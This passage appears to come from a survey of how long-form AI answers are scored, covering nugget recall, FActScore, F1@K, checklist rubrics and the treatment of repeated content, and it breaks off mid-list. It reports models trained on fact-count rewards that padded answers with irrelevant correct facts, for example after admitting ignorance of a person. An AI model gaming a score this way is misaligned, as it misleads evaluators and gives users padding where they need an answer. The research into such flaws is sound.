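The TREC tasks on retrieval-augmented generation have no precision term for nuggets. Pradeep and colleagues define six scores for 2024, all of them forms of recall. A nugget scores 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. The "all" score is the average over every nugget in the key, and the "vital" score is the average over the vital ones. The "weighted" score counts each okay nugget half as much as a vital one:

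W = (sum of vital scores + 0.5 × sum of okay scores) / (number of vital nuggets + 0.5 × number of okay nuggets)

Each of the three has a strict version, in which partial support scores 0. Strict vital recall, the share of vital nuggets with full support, was the main score in 2024.

Pradeep and colleagues print two sets of labels for their sample answer about African rulers and the triangle trade. In one set, GPT-4o had written the key and done the matching. In the other, a NIST assessor had edited a machine-drafted key and matched the answer by hand. Applying the formulas to both sets gives these scores:

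| Score | GPT-4o's key and matching | Edited key, assessor's matching |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| All, strict | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Vital | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Vital, strict | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Weighted | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Weighted, strict | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The strict and ordinary scores in the second column are the same because the assessor never used the partial label. Strict vital recall drops from 0.44 to 0.17 largely because different nuggets were chosen as vital. The edited key has six vital nuggets, including alliances with European traders and rulers' control of the interior, and the assessor found only one of them in the answer. The nugget about rulers receiving firearms is labeled vital in GPT-4o's key but only okay in the edited one.

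Surplus information does not affect any of these scores. The answer includes a 37-word explanation of the three stages of the triangular trade. This explanation matches no nugget in either key, so deleting it would leave all twelve scores unchanged.

Upadhyay and colleagues kept strict vital recall for 2025 and added a measure of breadth. Assessors or a model assign each nugget to one part of the question, called a sub-narrative. An answer covers a sub-narrative if it fully supports at least one of the nuggets assigned to it. For the question about sport and society, one statement that athletes' pay is highly unequal was enough to cover the part about pay. The measure can show that an answer omits part of the question, but not whether it contains enough information about the parts it mentions.

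These evaluations do use the word "precision", but with other meanings. In the 2025 task, weighted precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the sentences they accompany, with half credit for partial support. Li and colleagues describe ARGUE, a framework for evaluating long reports that pairs nugget recall with sentence precision. Besides completeness, it checks accuracy and verifiability. A true, well-cited sentence can raise these precision scores even if it is about something nobody asked.

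The only restraint on surplus in either year was a limit of 400 words per answer. Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge that their main score "needs to be balanced by the length of the answer", and report average length in a separate column. Later users of the scores don't always report length. *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?* (2026), a study of how to choose between rewordings of a search query, judges the resulting answers with an "all" score and a strict vital score from the 2024 task, neither of which includes a term for surplus.

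The TREC F-score allowed an answer more length for each nugget it matched, so a question that needed few facts called for a short answer. The 400-word limit, however, is the same for every question. At roughly five characters a word, it comes to 2,000 characters, which was the TREC allowance for 20 nuggets. An answer that matched all five nuggets in the library key and ran to 2,000 characters would have an F of 0.77 with β at 3, but its strict vital recall would be perfect.

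The limit penalises surplus only when the extra material displaces something vital. That can happen with a question about sport and society, where a complete answer might need all 400 words. With the library question it can't, and the strict versions of the newer scores come out like this:

| Answer | Vital | All | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
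| C | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

All three answers get a perfect main score. B is the best answer by the other two scores because, unlike the main score, they penalize an answer for omitting okay nuggets, and B has one while A has none. The four facts outside the key do not lower B's scores. A developer who tuned a system to the "all" or "weighted" score would have a reason to include every okay nugget that fits into 400 words.

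### Counting everything in the answer with a language model

Voorhees's assessors couldn't list everything in an answer, but a language model can do so in seconds. An evaluator can therefore have a model split the whole answer into units, check each against the key and compute precision directly as the share of units that match.

Answer A gets 3/3. Answer B gets 4/8, or 3/8 if only required units count as matches. To make okay nuggets neutral, an evaluator could leave them out of both the numerator and the denominator, which would give B 3/7. A scores higher than B in all three versions, as it should. C gets full marks whether or not the evaluator removes repeats first, since everything in it matches.

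Abbasiantaeb, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Gold*, built a system of this kind, called CONE-RAG, for a 2024 TREC task on conversational search. NIST assessors had copied 2,279 key nuggets out of relevant passages for 79 points in the conversations. GPT-4o copies nuggets out of the response being scored in the same way. A smaller model then checks whether each response nugget implies each key nugget. Precision is the share of response nuggets that imply at least one key nugget.

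Of the 19 fully automatic runs, 14 had a precision between 0.42 and 0.47 against the human key. Taken literally, these scores mean that more than half of their output was surplus. There are reasons to think that figure is too high, and others to think it is too low.

The key's nuggets averaged 32 words, while those GPT-4o extracted from the same passages averaged 14. A short statement can't imply a longer one that contains more information. If a key has "open on Saturdays from 10 to 4" as one nugget, and a model splits the answer into "opens at 10" and "closes at 4", neither piece implies the nugget, so both count as surplus.

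CONE-RAG's recall figures suggest that unit-by-unit matching misses many matches. One run had a recall of 0.138 by this method and 0.368 when a model compared each nugget in the key with the whole response. The gap was just as wide when the key consisted of GPT-4o's own shorter nuggets, so the difference in length can't be the only cause. Many of the unmatched units probably belonged to facts in the key, which would make the true share of surplus smaller than it appears.

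The extraction instructions could have the opposite effect, making precision too high. GPT-4o is instructed to extract nuggets "related to the user query", so a remark with no bearing on the question may never become a unit. The denominator would then omit the most obvious kind of surplus.

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues checked part of the system against human judgments. Crowd workers judged 1,356 pairs of a response and a nugget from the key, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority verdict 90% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.61). The ranking of runs by recall based on the model's matches had a Kendall correlation of 0.867 with the ranking based on the crowd workers' matches. These results are good, but they concern only recall. The crowd workers didn't judge whether the model had found everything in a response, or whether the unmatched units were unnecessary.

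Precision was also less stable than recall. When the researchers ranked the runs with different versions of the key, recall gave the more consistent order in five of six comparisons. Removing duplicate nuggets from the human key produced rankings that correlated with the originals at 0.848 for recall but only 0.591 for precision. The precision figure means that about one pair of runs in five switched order. Most runs had such similar precision that small changes in matching were enough to reorder them.

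*BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026), a medical evaluation, has a similar gap in its validation. Experts wrote answers and nuggets for biomedical questions. A Llama model extracts nuggets from each system's answer, and a second model represents every nugget's meaning as a list of numbers. A statistical procedure then matches pairs that are similar enough. Average precision was 36%, 38% or 45%, depending on which of three models represented the meanings.

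Gupta and colleagues treat the highest precision and recall figures as the best performance, but a more lenient matcher raises both, whether or not the extra matches are right. They ranked 30 systems by nugget recall and compared each model's ranking with one based on human annotation. The model with the lowest precision figure matched the human ranking most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.876 for the model with the highest precision figure. They report no such comparison for nugget precision.

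Extraction also introduces errors. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the researchers independently labelled 300 statements that the program VeriScore had extracted as factual claims from model-written answers. Both judged that 24 of them weren't claims. Each of these would count as a unit of surplus in a score for precision against a key.

Some evaluators count an answer's sentences instead of splitting it into smaller units. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) scores summaries against a list of key facts. Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary contains, and conciseness is the share of its sentences that match at least one key fact. In the paper's example, a three-sentence summary contains three of four key facts, and two of its sentences match at least one, so it is 75% complete and 66% concise.

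Counting sentences is much easier than counting facts, and two people will nearly always get the same number. But a sentence with one key fact and five unnecessary ones counts as fully concise. If the writer of answer B had put all eight facts in one sentence, the answer's conciseness would be 100%.

Song and colleagues report better agreement with human judgments than earlier automatic methods, especially on completeness and conciseness. However, the human conciseness scores were calculated with the same formula, using people's matches between key facts and the summaries. The comparison therefore tests whether the model matches facts as people do. It does not test whether readers would find the unmatched sentences unnecessary. This matters more now that researchers also use such scores to shape a model's output, as *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) does with completeness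 and conciseness. A system optimised for this conciseness score could learn to write longer sentences.

Language models have made it easy to count the unnecessary units in an answer, but nobody has yet shown that their counts are accurate. Newer models than GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 will probably split answers into units and match them more accurately. A direct test would compare a model's totals with those of people who marked every unnecessary unit in the same answers.

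### Useful facts that the key lacks

Even if the count is perfect, a fact missing from the key may be useful to the reader. GPT-4o extracted 6,680 nuggets from the passages that the NIST assessors had used for the CONE-RAG key, and Abbasiantaeb and colleagues found no counterpart among the human nuggets for 2,491 of them. Some of these may be trivial, but they come from passages that assessors had judged relevant, and an answer would lose precision for including any of them.

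Gaps in the key distort precision more than recall. Suppose an assessor rereads answer B and decides that two of its four extra facts belonged in the key as okay nuggets. B's precision rises from 4/8 to 6/8, while A's stays at 3/3. Strict vital recall remains 1.0 for every answer. If the two facts were vital, recall would change too, but the new denominator would be the same for every answer. The correction raises precision only for answers that contain the missing facts.

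Precision against the key also treats all unmatched units alike. A false closing time, an irrelevant remark about the building's history and a helpful warning about roadworks each lower the score by the same amount.

One reply is that the objection doesn't apply when the task fixes what an answer may contain. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives a model a list of claims to write from, then measures the precision and recall of the response's claims against that list. In the full version of the task, the model must include every claim and add nothing, so any claim outside the list counts as an error. In the partial version, the model may leave claims out, and only precision is scored. This suits a request to rewrite a set of notes, but someone asking an open question seldom supplies such a list.

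For open questions, an evaluator can make the key more complete by building it partly from the answers, as Voorhees's assessors did. If a fact appeared in a response but not in the key, an assessor had been able to consider it, so its absence was some evidence that it wasn't worth including. If the key is drawn only from documents, the assessor may never have seen the missing fact. However, new systems can produce facts that nobody has considered, so someone has to keep extending a key built from answers.

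Another reply is to judge surplus against the question instead of the key. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to questions about images, uses a list of facts only to score completeness. To score relevance, an evaluator gives each sentence of the answer 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how well it addresses the question and the image. A helpful sentence can get full marks even if none of its content is on the list.

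VeriScore credits any claim that a web search supports, relevant or not. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that, for methods that produce long responses, filtering for relevance lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a broader set of prompts. The drop is probably smaller for biographies because almost any fact about a person is relevant to their biography.

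But relevance is a weaker standard than Grice's. The library's borrowing rules are relevant to a question about visiting, but the visitor didn't ask about them. To measure surplus, an evaluator has to judge whether the answer needed the information.

*AuthTrace* (2026), a benchmark of questions about one author's writings, uses a language model to grade coverage and excess together. The model checks which expected claims the answer contains, looks for irrelevant, incorrect or repetitive material, and gives a single mark from 0 to 3. The top mark requires nearly complete coverage and no significant irrelevant content. Unlike a formula, a model can use common sense about an extra fact, but a middling mark doesn't show whether the answer left something out or added too much.

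Separately from its nugget scores, BioACE, by Gupta and colleagues, has a model label each sentence of an answer as required, unnecessary, borderline or inappropriate, without consulting a key. A sentence can be unnecessary because it is trivial or irrelevant, only advises seeing a health professional, or would overload the reader. The paper calls the share of required sentences "completeness", which is misleading because it is a form of precision. An answer consisting of one required sentence would score 100%, even if it left out other required information.

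This time they also compared the results with human labels for surplus. They ranked 30 systems on 40 questions by a measure based on the unnecessary sentences. They call this measure redundancy, although their reasons for the label mostly describe surplus. The next table shows Spearman correlations between rankings from four models' labels and those from human labels.

| Labelling model | Required sentences | Unnecessary sentences |
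|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, trained on the task | 0.827 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | 0.859 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3 14B, untrained | 0.613 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 0.853 | 0.047 |

The first two rows are the best evidence so far that a model can rank systems by surplus much as people do, without using a key or counting facts. In the last row, Qwen3 8B ranked systems by their required sentences almost as well as Llama did, but its ranking by unnecessary sentences was close to random. Another model, Mistral 7B, never labelled a sentence unnecessary until the researchers had trained it on the task. A model that can recognise required sentences may be unable to recognise unnecessary ones, so an evaluator has to test the two abilities separately.

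## Atomic-fact scores: true information versus needed information

An evaluator without an answer key can still split an answer into facts and check whether each one is true. FActScore does this, and so do most later scores for the factual accuracy of long answers. These scores are mainly meant to catch false statements, but a system can avoid false statements by saying very little, so several of them also reward an answer for saying more.

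### FActScore and its ten-fact floor

Min and colleagues' FActScore is the share of an answer's facts that a chosen source supports, with every fact weighted equally. All three library answers contain only true facts, so each scores 100%. The single sentence "The library is open on Saturdays" would also score 100%.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its score by giving fewer facts. Their definition includes no penalty for this, but their software lowers the score of any answer with fewer facts than a threshold, γ, which is 10 by default, according to a copy of its instructions on ecosyste.ms. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that without a penalty, an answer with a single fact, if correct, scores 100%, while an answer with 99 correct facts out of 100 scores 99%.

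That paper prints the penalty as exp((1 − γ)/n), where n is the number of facts and γ is 10. The brackets are probably misplaced, because this formula would cut the score of an answer with exactly ten facts to 41% of its value. The formula exp(1 − γ/n) equals 1 at ten facts and falls smoothly as the number of facts drops below ten. It cuts the score of an answer with three facts to exp(1 − 10/3), or about 10%, of its value.

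### F1 at K

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added a substitute for recall. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe its steps. A language model splits the answer using FActScore's prompt, rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, and drops facts it considers irrelevant. It then checks the rest against search results. If S of an answer's T facts have support, the score is

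P = S / T

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

where K is the number of supported facts that earns full recall. If S is 0, the score is 0. The table shows the results for the library answers when K is 64, counting every fact as true and keeping all repeats.

| Answer | Facts, repeats included | FActScore, no penalty | FActScore, with penalty | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (concise) | 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
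| B (four facts outside the key) | 8 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| C (every nugget three times) | 9 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

The repetitive answer ranks first and the complete short answer ranks last. When every fact is true, precision is 1 for all three answers, so their scores differ only because of the number of facts. The ten-fact floor and K both set a target for that number regardless of the question. Answer A gives a visitor the three facts they need, but it falls seven facts short of the floor and 61 short of K.

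Lowering K to 11 reduces the gaps without changing the order. A then scores 0.43, B 0.84 and C 0.90. That was the lowest K in Song and colleagues' main comparison, used for conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Setting K to 3 to suit this question gives all three answers 1.00, which removes A's disadvantage but doesn't penalize B's extra facts or C's repeats. An answer with three true facts about the building's history would also score 1.00, because K specifies how many facts an answer needs and not which ones.

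### Where K comes from

For each type of task, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of facts extracted from all the tested models' answers. K was 26 for biographies and 21 for questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. K therefore depends on how much these models usually write. If most of them wrote longer answers, K would rise, and an unchanged answer would score lower.

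Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure "favors longer outputs" and penalises brief, direct answers when other models add auxiliary information. For example, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0 across six types of task, while a later version wrote about nine and averaged 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to lower recall. The comparison does not show whether the shorter answers lacked anything a reader needed.

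*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rescored the same biographies with different values of K. The untrained model scored 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29, but the order of the methods that wrote full-length answers stayed the same. When the researchers added one more set of answers to the pool, the median for biographies rose from 20 to 23, and the only significant gain for a method that wrote full-length answers disappeared. Rankings by F1@K may therefore be fairly stable, but a single score means little unless K is reported with it.

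Jafari and colleagues call fixed targets of this kind brittle. In their view, the right number of facts depends on the question, the level of detail requested and the reader's need, and an evaluator cannot infer any of these from other models' answers.

### What the filters remove

Training a model to maximise these scores shows the difference between true and needed information. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding precision alone made answers shorter and less detailed. When they also rewarded the number of correct facts, a model could add facts that the question didn't ask for. Asked who Leon Wildes is, one model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

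They added a third reward, which a model earns when a judge prefers its answer to one from the original model. The full formula is

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

where F is the number of supported facts, T is the total number of facts, and λ and μ set the weight of the last two terms. Even the first term, which resembles precision, gives A 0.75, B 0.89 and C 0.90, because adding 1 to the denominator matters less as the number of facts grows.

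Chen and colleagues report that their trained model was 23.1 percentage points more precise on average, gave 23% more correct facts and remained as helpful as before. An independent rerun in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, with about a tenth of the training, didn't reproduce those gains. There, the judge's term added only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3, so irrelevant facts could easily outweigh it. One answer from that project scored 0.93 on the precision term after admitting to knowing nothing about a garden designer called Diego Suarez and then explaining that garden designers consider climate and soil.

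SAFE's relevance check addresses this sort of answer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes it as filtering out irrelevant facts before the search. Song and colleagues found that it also removed claims worth checking. Their own program, VeriScore, has no relevance check and instead extracts only verifiable claims, each defined as a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It excludes advice, opinions and fiction, so stories yielded 0.03 claims per sentence, compared with 2.31 for continuations of non-fiction books.

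Unlike the relevance check, that restriction selects claims by whether they can be verified. VeriScore would count all four needless facts about the library because they are verifiable. It would ignore the advice "Come early, because the car park fills up", although a visitor might find it useful.

Evaluators also have to decide how an irrelevant fact affects the score. In the original human version of FActScore, annotators labelled 50.0% of ChatGPT's facts supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, with the remaining 14.2% representing prompts it declined. The published score of 58.3% equals 50.0 divided by the sum of the three percentages, so an irrelevant fact lowered the score as much as an unsupported one. Dropping irrelevant facts from the total would have raised ChatGPT's score to 64.5% and PerplexityAI's from 71.5% to 85.4%. The automatic version has no label for irrelevant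 facts and only checks whether a fact is true, given some retrieved passages.

The relevance filter in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* also seems to count irrelevant facts against an answer. On the broader of the paper's two prompt sets, the untrained model's credited claims fell from 19.9 to 15.9 per answer with the filter, and its precision fell by almost the same proportion, from 0.618 to 0.491.

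Suppose a filter catches all four of answer B's facts outside the key. The next table shows B's scores under both treatments.

| Treatment of B's four outside facts | FActScore, with penalty | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as true facts | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Remove them completely | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Keep them in the total without credit | 0.39 | 0.11 |

B still scores higher than A, which has 0.10 and 0.09, because B's okay nugget gives it four facts, while A has three. C keeps its 0.89 and 0.25 because all its repeats are relevant, and its lead over B grows. With the ten-fact floor, removing the surplus facts lowers B's score more than counting them against it, because removal leaves B further below the floor.

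In practice, a filter might not catch all four, because a fact can be relevant without being required. The rules for human annotators in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* excluded unrequested detail, but counted any fact about a person's life, family, education, career, work or legacy as relevant to a biography. Under a similar rule, the library's founding date and architect would also count as relevant.

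Relevance is also hard to judge. The two annotators agreed on 84% of claims, with a kappa of 0.54. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the model's "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones. A filter like this lets through few plainly off-topic claims, but it discards many that belong in the answer. A stricter filter that kept only required facts would need an answer key to define what the question requires.

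### Errors in the facts that matter most

Equal weighting also means that a mistake in the main point lowers the score no more than a mistake in a passing detail. Wanner and colleagues tested this in their 2025 study with 6,733 questions from six data sets. Some questions had a single answer, and others were open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o wrote a paragraph in reply to each, then produced two altered versions, one with the most important information removed and one with it falsified. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the first version left out the sentence naming the Apache, and the second described him as a leader of the Sioux.

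The researchers scored all three versions with FActScore and strict nugget recall. They also computed vital precision and vital recall, which count only the vital claims in the answer and the vital nuggets in the key. The figures are percentages.

| Questions | Score | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | FActScore | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Single-answer | Vital precision | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
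| Single-answer | Nugget recall | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Single-answer | Vital recall | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Open-ended | FActScore | 83.6 | 83.6 | 78.8 |
| Open-ended | Vital precision | 82.7 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Open-ended | Nugget recall | 24.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| Open-ended | Vital recall | 40.9 | 29.9 | 37.9 |

Removing the key fact from answers to single-answer questions barely changed FActScore. Falsifying it lowered the score by six points, close to the four to five points expected from one false claim when the original answers averaged 22 equally weighted claims. Vital precision fell by 24 points when the key fact was falsified, mainly because it averages over fewer than five claims. Like FActScore, it barely changed when the key fact was removed.

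Vital recall did detect omissions, falling by 25 points on single-answer questions. It fell less when the key fact was false, possibly because some altered answers still contained the right information. For example, the falsified Geronimo answer calls him Sioux but then places him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache.

Wanner and colleagues also tried an all-or-nothing version that flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. On single-answer questions, it flagged 89.5% of the falsified answers, but also 45.0% of the originals. A corresponding test for missing nuggets flagged 68.1% of the answers with the key fact removed and 54.3% of the originals. Because both tests flagged about half of the unaltered answers, a flag is weak evidence that any particular answer is insufficient. GPT-4o also wrote, altered and graded all the answers, so the study can't show whether readers would have considered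 the same facts vital.

The main proposal in effect gives vital claims a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. An appendix tests an alternative in which a model ranks the claims by importance and the weights fall in equal steps down the list. This separated the three versions less clearly than the 1-or-0 weights did. It also assumes that each claim matters more than the next, which Wanner and colleagues say is usually untrue. They leave the choice of weights open, but suggest that it should reflect users' preferences and may vary with question type.

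If the labels match the library key, all three library answers get 100% for both vital precision and vital recall. A is no longer at a disadvantage for being short. But these scores cover only vital information, so they give no reason to prefer A to B or C.

### From fixed counts to reference facts

FActScore and SAFE are now mainly starting points for other methods. Some successors change how the score is computed but not what it counts. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version that keeps the assumption of equal weights, and *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore. Scores based on K also remain in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the judge, and calls the part that depends on K "helpfulness". By that standard, answer C is three times as helpful as answer A until the count reaches K.

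Other researchers have replaced K with a list of facts for each question. *VeriFact* (2025) supplies reference facts so that evaluators can compute recall directly, as Jafari and colleagues do with their weighted list. These methods bring atomic-fact scoring closer to nugget scoring, since an answer has to contain particular facts and other facts can't substitute for them.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate example, GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about everyday photographs. Each question has a checklist in three tiers, weighted 0.6 for content a correct answer must have, 0.3 for content that improves it and 0.1 for background. When many facts would do equally well, such as dishes that use a certain ingredient, a check can require at least two from a list, so the required number is specific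 to the question, unlike K.

Within a tier, each check earns 1 point if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it, and 0 if it omits it. A contradicted check loses 2 points and counts as two checks in the denominator. Suppose the three vital library nuggets form the top tier. An answer that omits only the closing time scores 2/3, or 0.67, in that tier. If it gives a false closing time instead, it scores (2 − 2)/(2 + 2), or 0. The lower score seems fair because a visitor can look up a missing time but may rely on a wrong one.

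Proportional rescaling gives the top tier a weight of 2/3 when the okay nuggets are in the second tier and there is no background tier. Answers A and C then score 0.67 overall, and B scores 0.83. An answer that covers only the essential content gets roughly a passing score, as the designers intended. B still comes first because of its okay nugget, and its four outside facts don't affect its score. GAMUT measures sufficiency much better than K does, but it places no limit on surplus.

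### What a truth score can contribute

Min and colleagues state that FActScore covers only precision, so it would be unfair to blame it for not measuring whether an answer includes the needed information. They recommend reporting it with the average number of facts and the share of prompts a model declines. They also include a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she became queen. The ten-fact floor does little harm in the task they studied, where human-written biographies averaged 29 facts, but it becomes a problem when an evaluator applies it to a question that needs only three.

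Truth scores also catch errors that matching against an answer key misses. When an answer gives two different closing times, a matcher ignores the wrong one, but a truth score counts it as false. An evaluator measuring how much an answer tells its reader should exclude false statements from the total, because they don't inform the reader.

The resulting count of true facts is probably somewhat low. In the human audit for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, counting only claims on which the two annotators agreed. The count also depends on the source. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for methods that wrote long answers, so an unsupported fact may just be missing from the source.

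Comparing the number of true facts with an answer key helps to reveal excess. All three library answers cover the three vital nuggets, but A contains three true statements, B eight and C nine. The differences of five for B and six for C show that these answers contain something beyond the required information, but not whether the excess is useful, needless or repeated.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, combine the two kinds of judgment in a training reward called FORK. A unit, roughly a sentence, counts towards precision only if it is both factually correct and necessary for some item on a checklist. A reward for checklist coverage alone had made answers longer and filled them with unnecessary or false content. With FORK, coverage was similar and answers were up to 2.6 times shorter. On one set of medical questions, a judging model chose the FORK-trained model's answers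 over the original model's 68.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the model trained with the coverage reward.

Judging whether a unit was necessary was harder than judging whether it was correct. Ryu and colleagues compared candidate grading models with stronger ones and found only moderate agreement on necessity, but higher agreement on correctness.

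## How repeated and overlapping content is treated

Answer C states each of the three vital library facts three times, yet it tied with the concise answer A under several scores and beat it under others. A search for copied sentences would detect the repetition in C, but repetition takes other forms, and some of it helps the reader. Suppose an answer has already said that the library opens at 10 and closes at 4 on Saturdays. The table shows four ways a later sentence can overlap with that statement.

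| Later sentence | Relation to the earlier one | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| "The library opens at 10 and closes at 4 on Saturdays." | Verbatim repetition | None |
| "On Saturdays the doors are open from ten until four." | Paraphrase | None |
| "You can visit at noon on Saturday." | Entailed: it must be true if the earlier sentence is | Little, though it may save some working out |
| "In short, come between 10 and 4." (at the end of a long answer) | Recap | Nothing new, but the main point is easier to find |

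A program can find verbatim repetition by comparing strings. Detecting paraphrase or entailment requires judging what the text means, and recognising a useful recap requires judging whether it helps the reader.

Overlap also occurs in answer keys, where a duplicate distorts the scores of every answer to that question, whereas a repeat in an answer wastes the reader's time.

### Repeats that earn nothing

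TREC's assessors marked each nugget at most once per run, under the rule that Dang and Lin set out. Each nugget belongs to one question, so in effect the limit is once per answer. A repeat therefore adds nothing to recall, and it doesn't extend the length allowance, because that grows with the number of nuggets matched. It can lower the score only by making the answer longer.

That penalty is small. C's three rounds of facts use 240 of its 300 permitted characters. With β at 3, a fourth round would bring the total to 320 characters and lower C's F-score from 1.00 to 0.99. Ten rounds, or 800 characters, would still score 0.86.

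Pyramid annotators recorded repeated information. *Applying the Pyramid Method in DUC 2005*, by Passonneau, Nenkova and colleagues, describes rules under which an annotator could select the same SCU again if its information recurred in a summary. Nenkova and colleagues report 359 cases of SCUs selected more than once, with up to seven selections of one SCU in a summary. They say this happens rather often when systems summarise several documents. This is unsurprising, since news articles about one event share facts, and most of the 2005 systems built summaries by copying sentences.

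The published formulas have no explicit rule for repeats, but they imply most of the answer. Nenkova and colleagues state that the original pyramid score runs from 0 to 1, which can only be true if repeats add no weight. In the earlier example pyramid, with two SCUs of weight 4, four of weight 3 and six of weight 2, an ideal summary of seven units has a total weight of 22. If repeats counted, a summary that stated one SCU of weight 4 seven times would have a total weight of 28 and a score of 1.27.

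It is less clear whether repeats count towards the size of the summary, which sets the denominator of the original score. The repetitive summary scores 4/22, or 0.18, if they do and 4/4, or 1.00, if they don't. The modified score doesn't use the summary's size, so it is 4/24, or 0.17, either way. DUC used only the modified score in 2006, so by then repeats could lower a system's score only by taking up space within the 250-word limit.

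DUC's assessors also rated each summary on five aspects of linguistic quality, one of which was avoiding repetition. Passonneau and colleagues found that none of the five ratings significantly predicted the pyramid score in 2006. This fits a score that ignores repeats, but it isn't strong evidence, because the analysis also controlled for which system wrote each summary, and that would have absorbed any system's general tendency to repeat content.

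People find it harder to agree on how often a summary states a fact than on whether it does, so any measure of repetition depends on the less reliable judgment. In the 2005 data, Passonneau and colleagues first treated two annotators as disagreeing completely if one found an SCU twice and the other found it three times. Under this rule, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.41 and 0.59 on the six topics that two people annotated. Giving partial credit in such cases raised alpha by 0.08 to 0.10 on every topic.

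An older method called relative utility can penalise repetition directly. As Nenkova and colleagues describe it, people rate every sentence in the source documents from 0 to 10 and mark which sentences contain similar information. A summary that includes two sentences marked as similar can lose credit. The method only works for systems that copy whole sentences, because a reworded sentence has no rating.

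### Partial credit and verbosity

Search evaluators sometimes give repeats partial credit. Clarke and colleagues introduced a measure called α-nDCG in 2008, in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, to score ranked lists of search results. If r earlier results already contain a nugget, the next result that contains it earns

gain = (1 − α)^r

With α at 0.5, the first mention of a nugget earns 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. Repeats earn some credit because an assessor may have been wrong about the earlier result, in which case the reader still needs the fact.

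Suppose a search about the library returns three pages. The first gives the opening time, the second gives it again, and the third gives the closing time. The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up each page's gains, which here are 1, 0.5 and 1.
2. Divide each gain by log₂(rank + 1), because readers are less likely to reach lower results, and add the results: 1/1 + 0.5/1.58 + 1/2 = 1.82.
3. Divide by the total for the best possible order, which puts the repeat last: 1/1 + 1/1.58 + 0.5/2 = 1.88. The score is 1.82/1.88, or 0.97.

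The discount suits choosing between results, where a page that repeats a fact takes the place of one that could have added something. It doesn't suit scoring a single answer, because repeats still raise the total. If an evaluator added up the gains within each library answer, C would score 1.75 for each of its three facts, or 5.25 in total, and A would score 3. TREC's mark-once rule is the special case where α is 1 and repeats get no credit.

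The organisers of TREC's Temporal Summarization track, which ran from 2013 to 2015, went further and charged for repeats. Systems sent out short updates about an unfolding event, such as a storm. Only the earliest update containing a nugget got credit for it. The organisers then estimated how many nugget-sized pieces of text each update took up:

verbosity = 1 + (words in the update − words that match a nugget) / (average words in a nugget)

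A 20-word update with 8 words that match a nugget has a verbosity of 2.5 if nuggets average 8 words. One version of the score divides the total credit for all updates by their total verbosity. An update that only repeats old information adds at least 1 to the total verbosity but no credit.

If a system sent each statement in the library answers as a separate update with no spare words, A would score 3/3 and C would score 3/9, ignoring the track's weights for importance and penalties for lateness. This is one of the few scores that put C clearly below A. However, both repeats and unmatched words lower it, so a low score could mean either that a system repeated itself or that it went off topic.

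### Filtering repeats out of atomic facts

Repetition can inflate an atomic-fact score, because every stated fact counts towards it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by stating ten times that he is a human. They also prompted a language model to repeat something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami in different words, and got the statements that he is a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league.

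Their remedy, Core, is a filter that an evaluator adds between splitting a text into claims and checking them. The whole procedure works like this:

1. An existing method, such as FActScore's, splits the text into claims.
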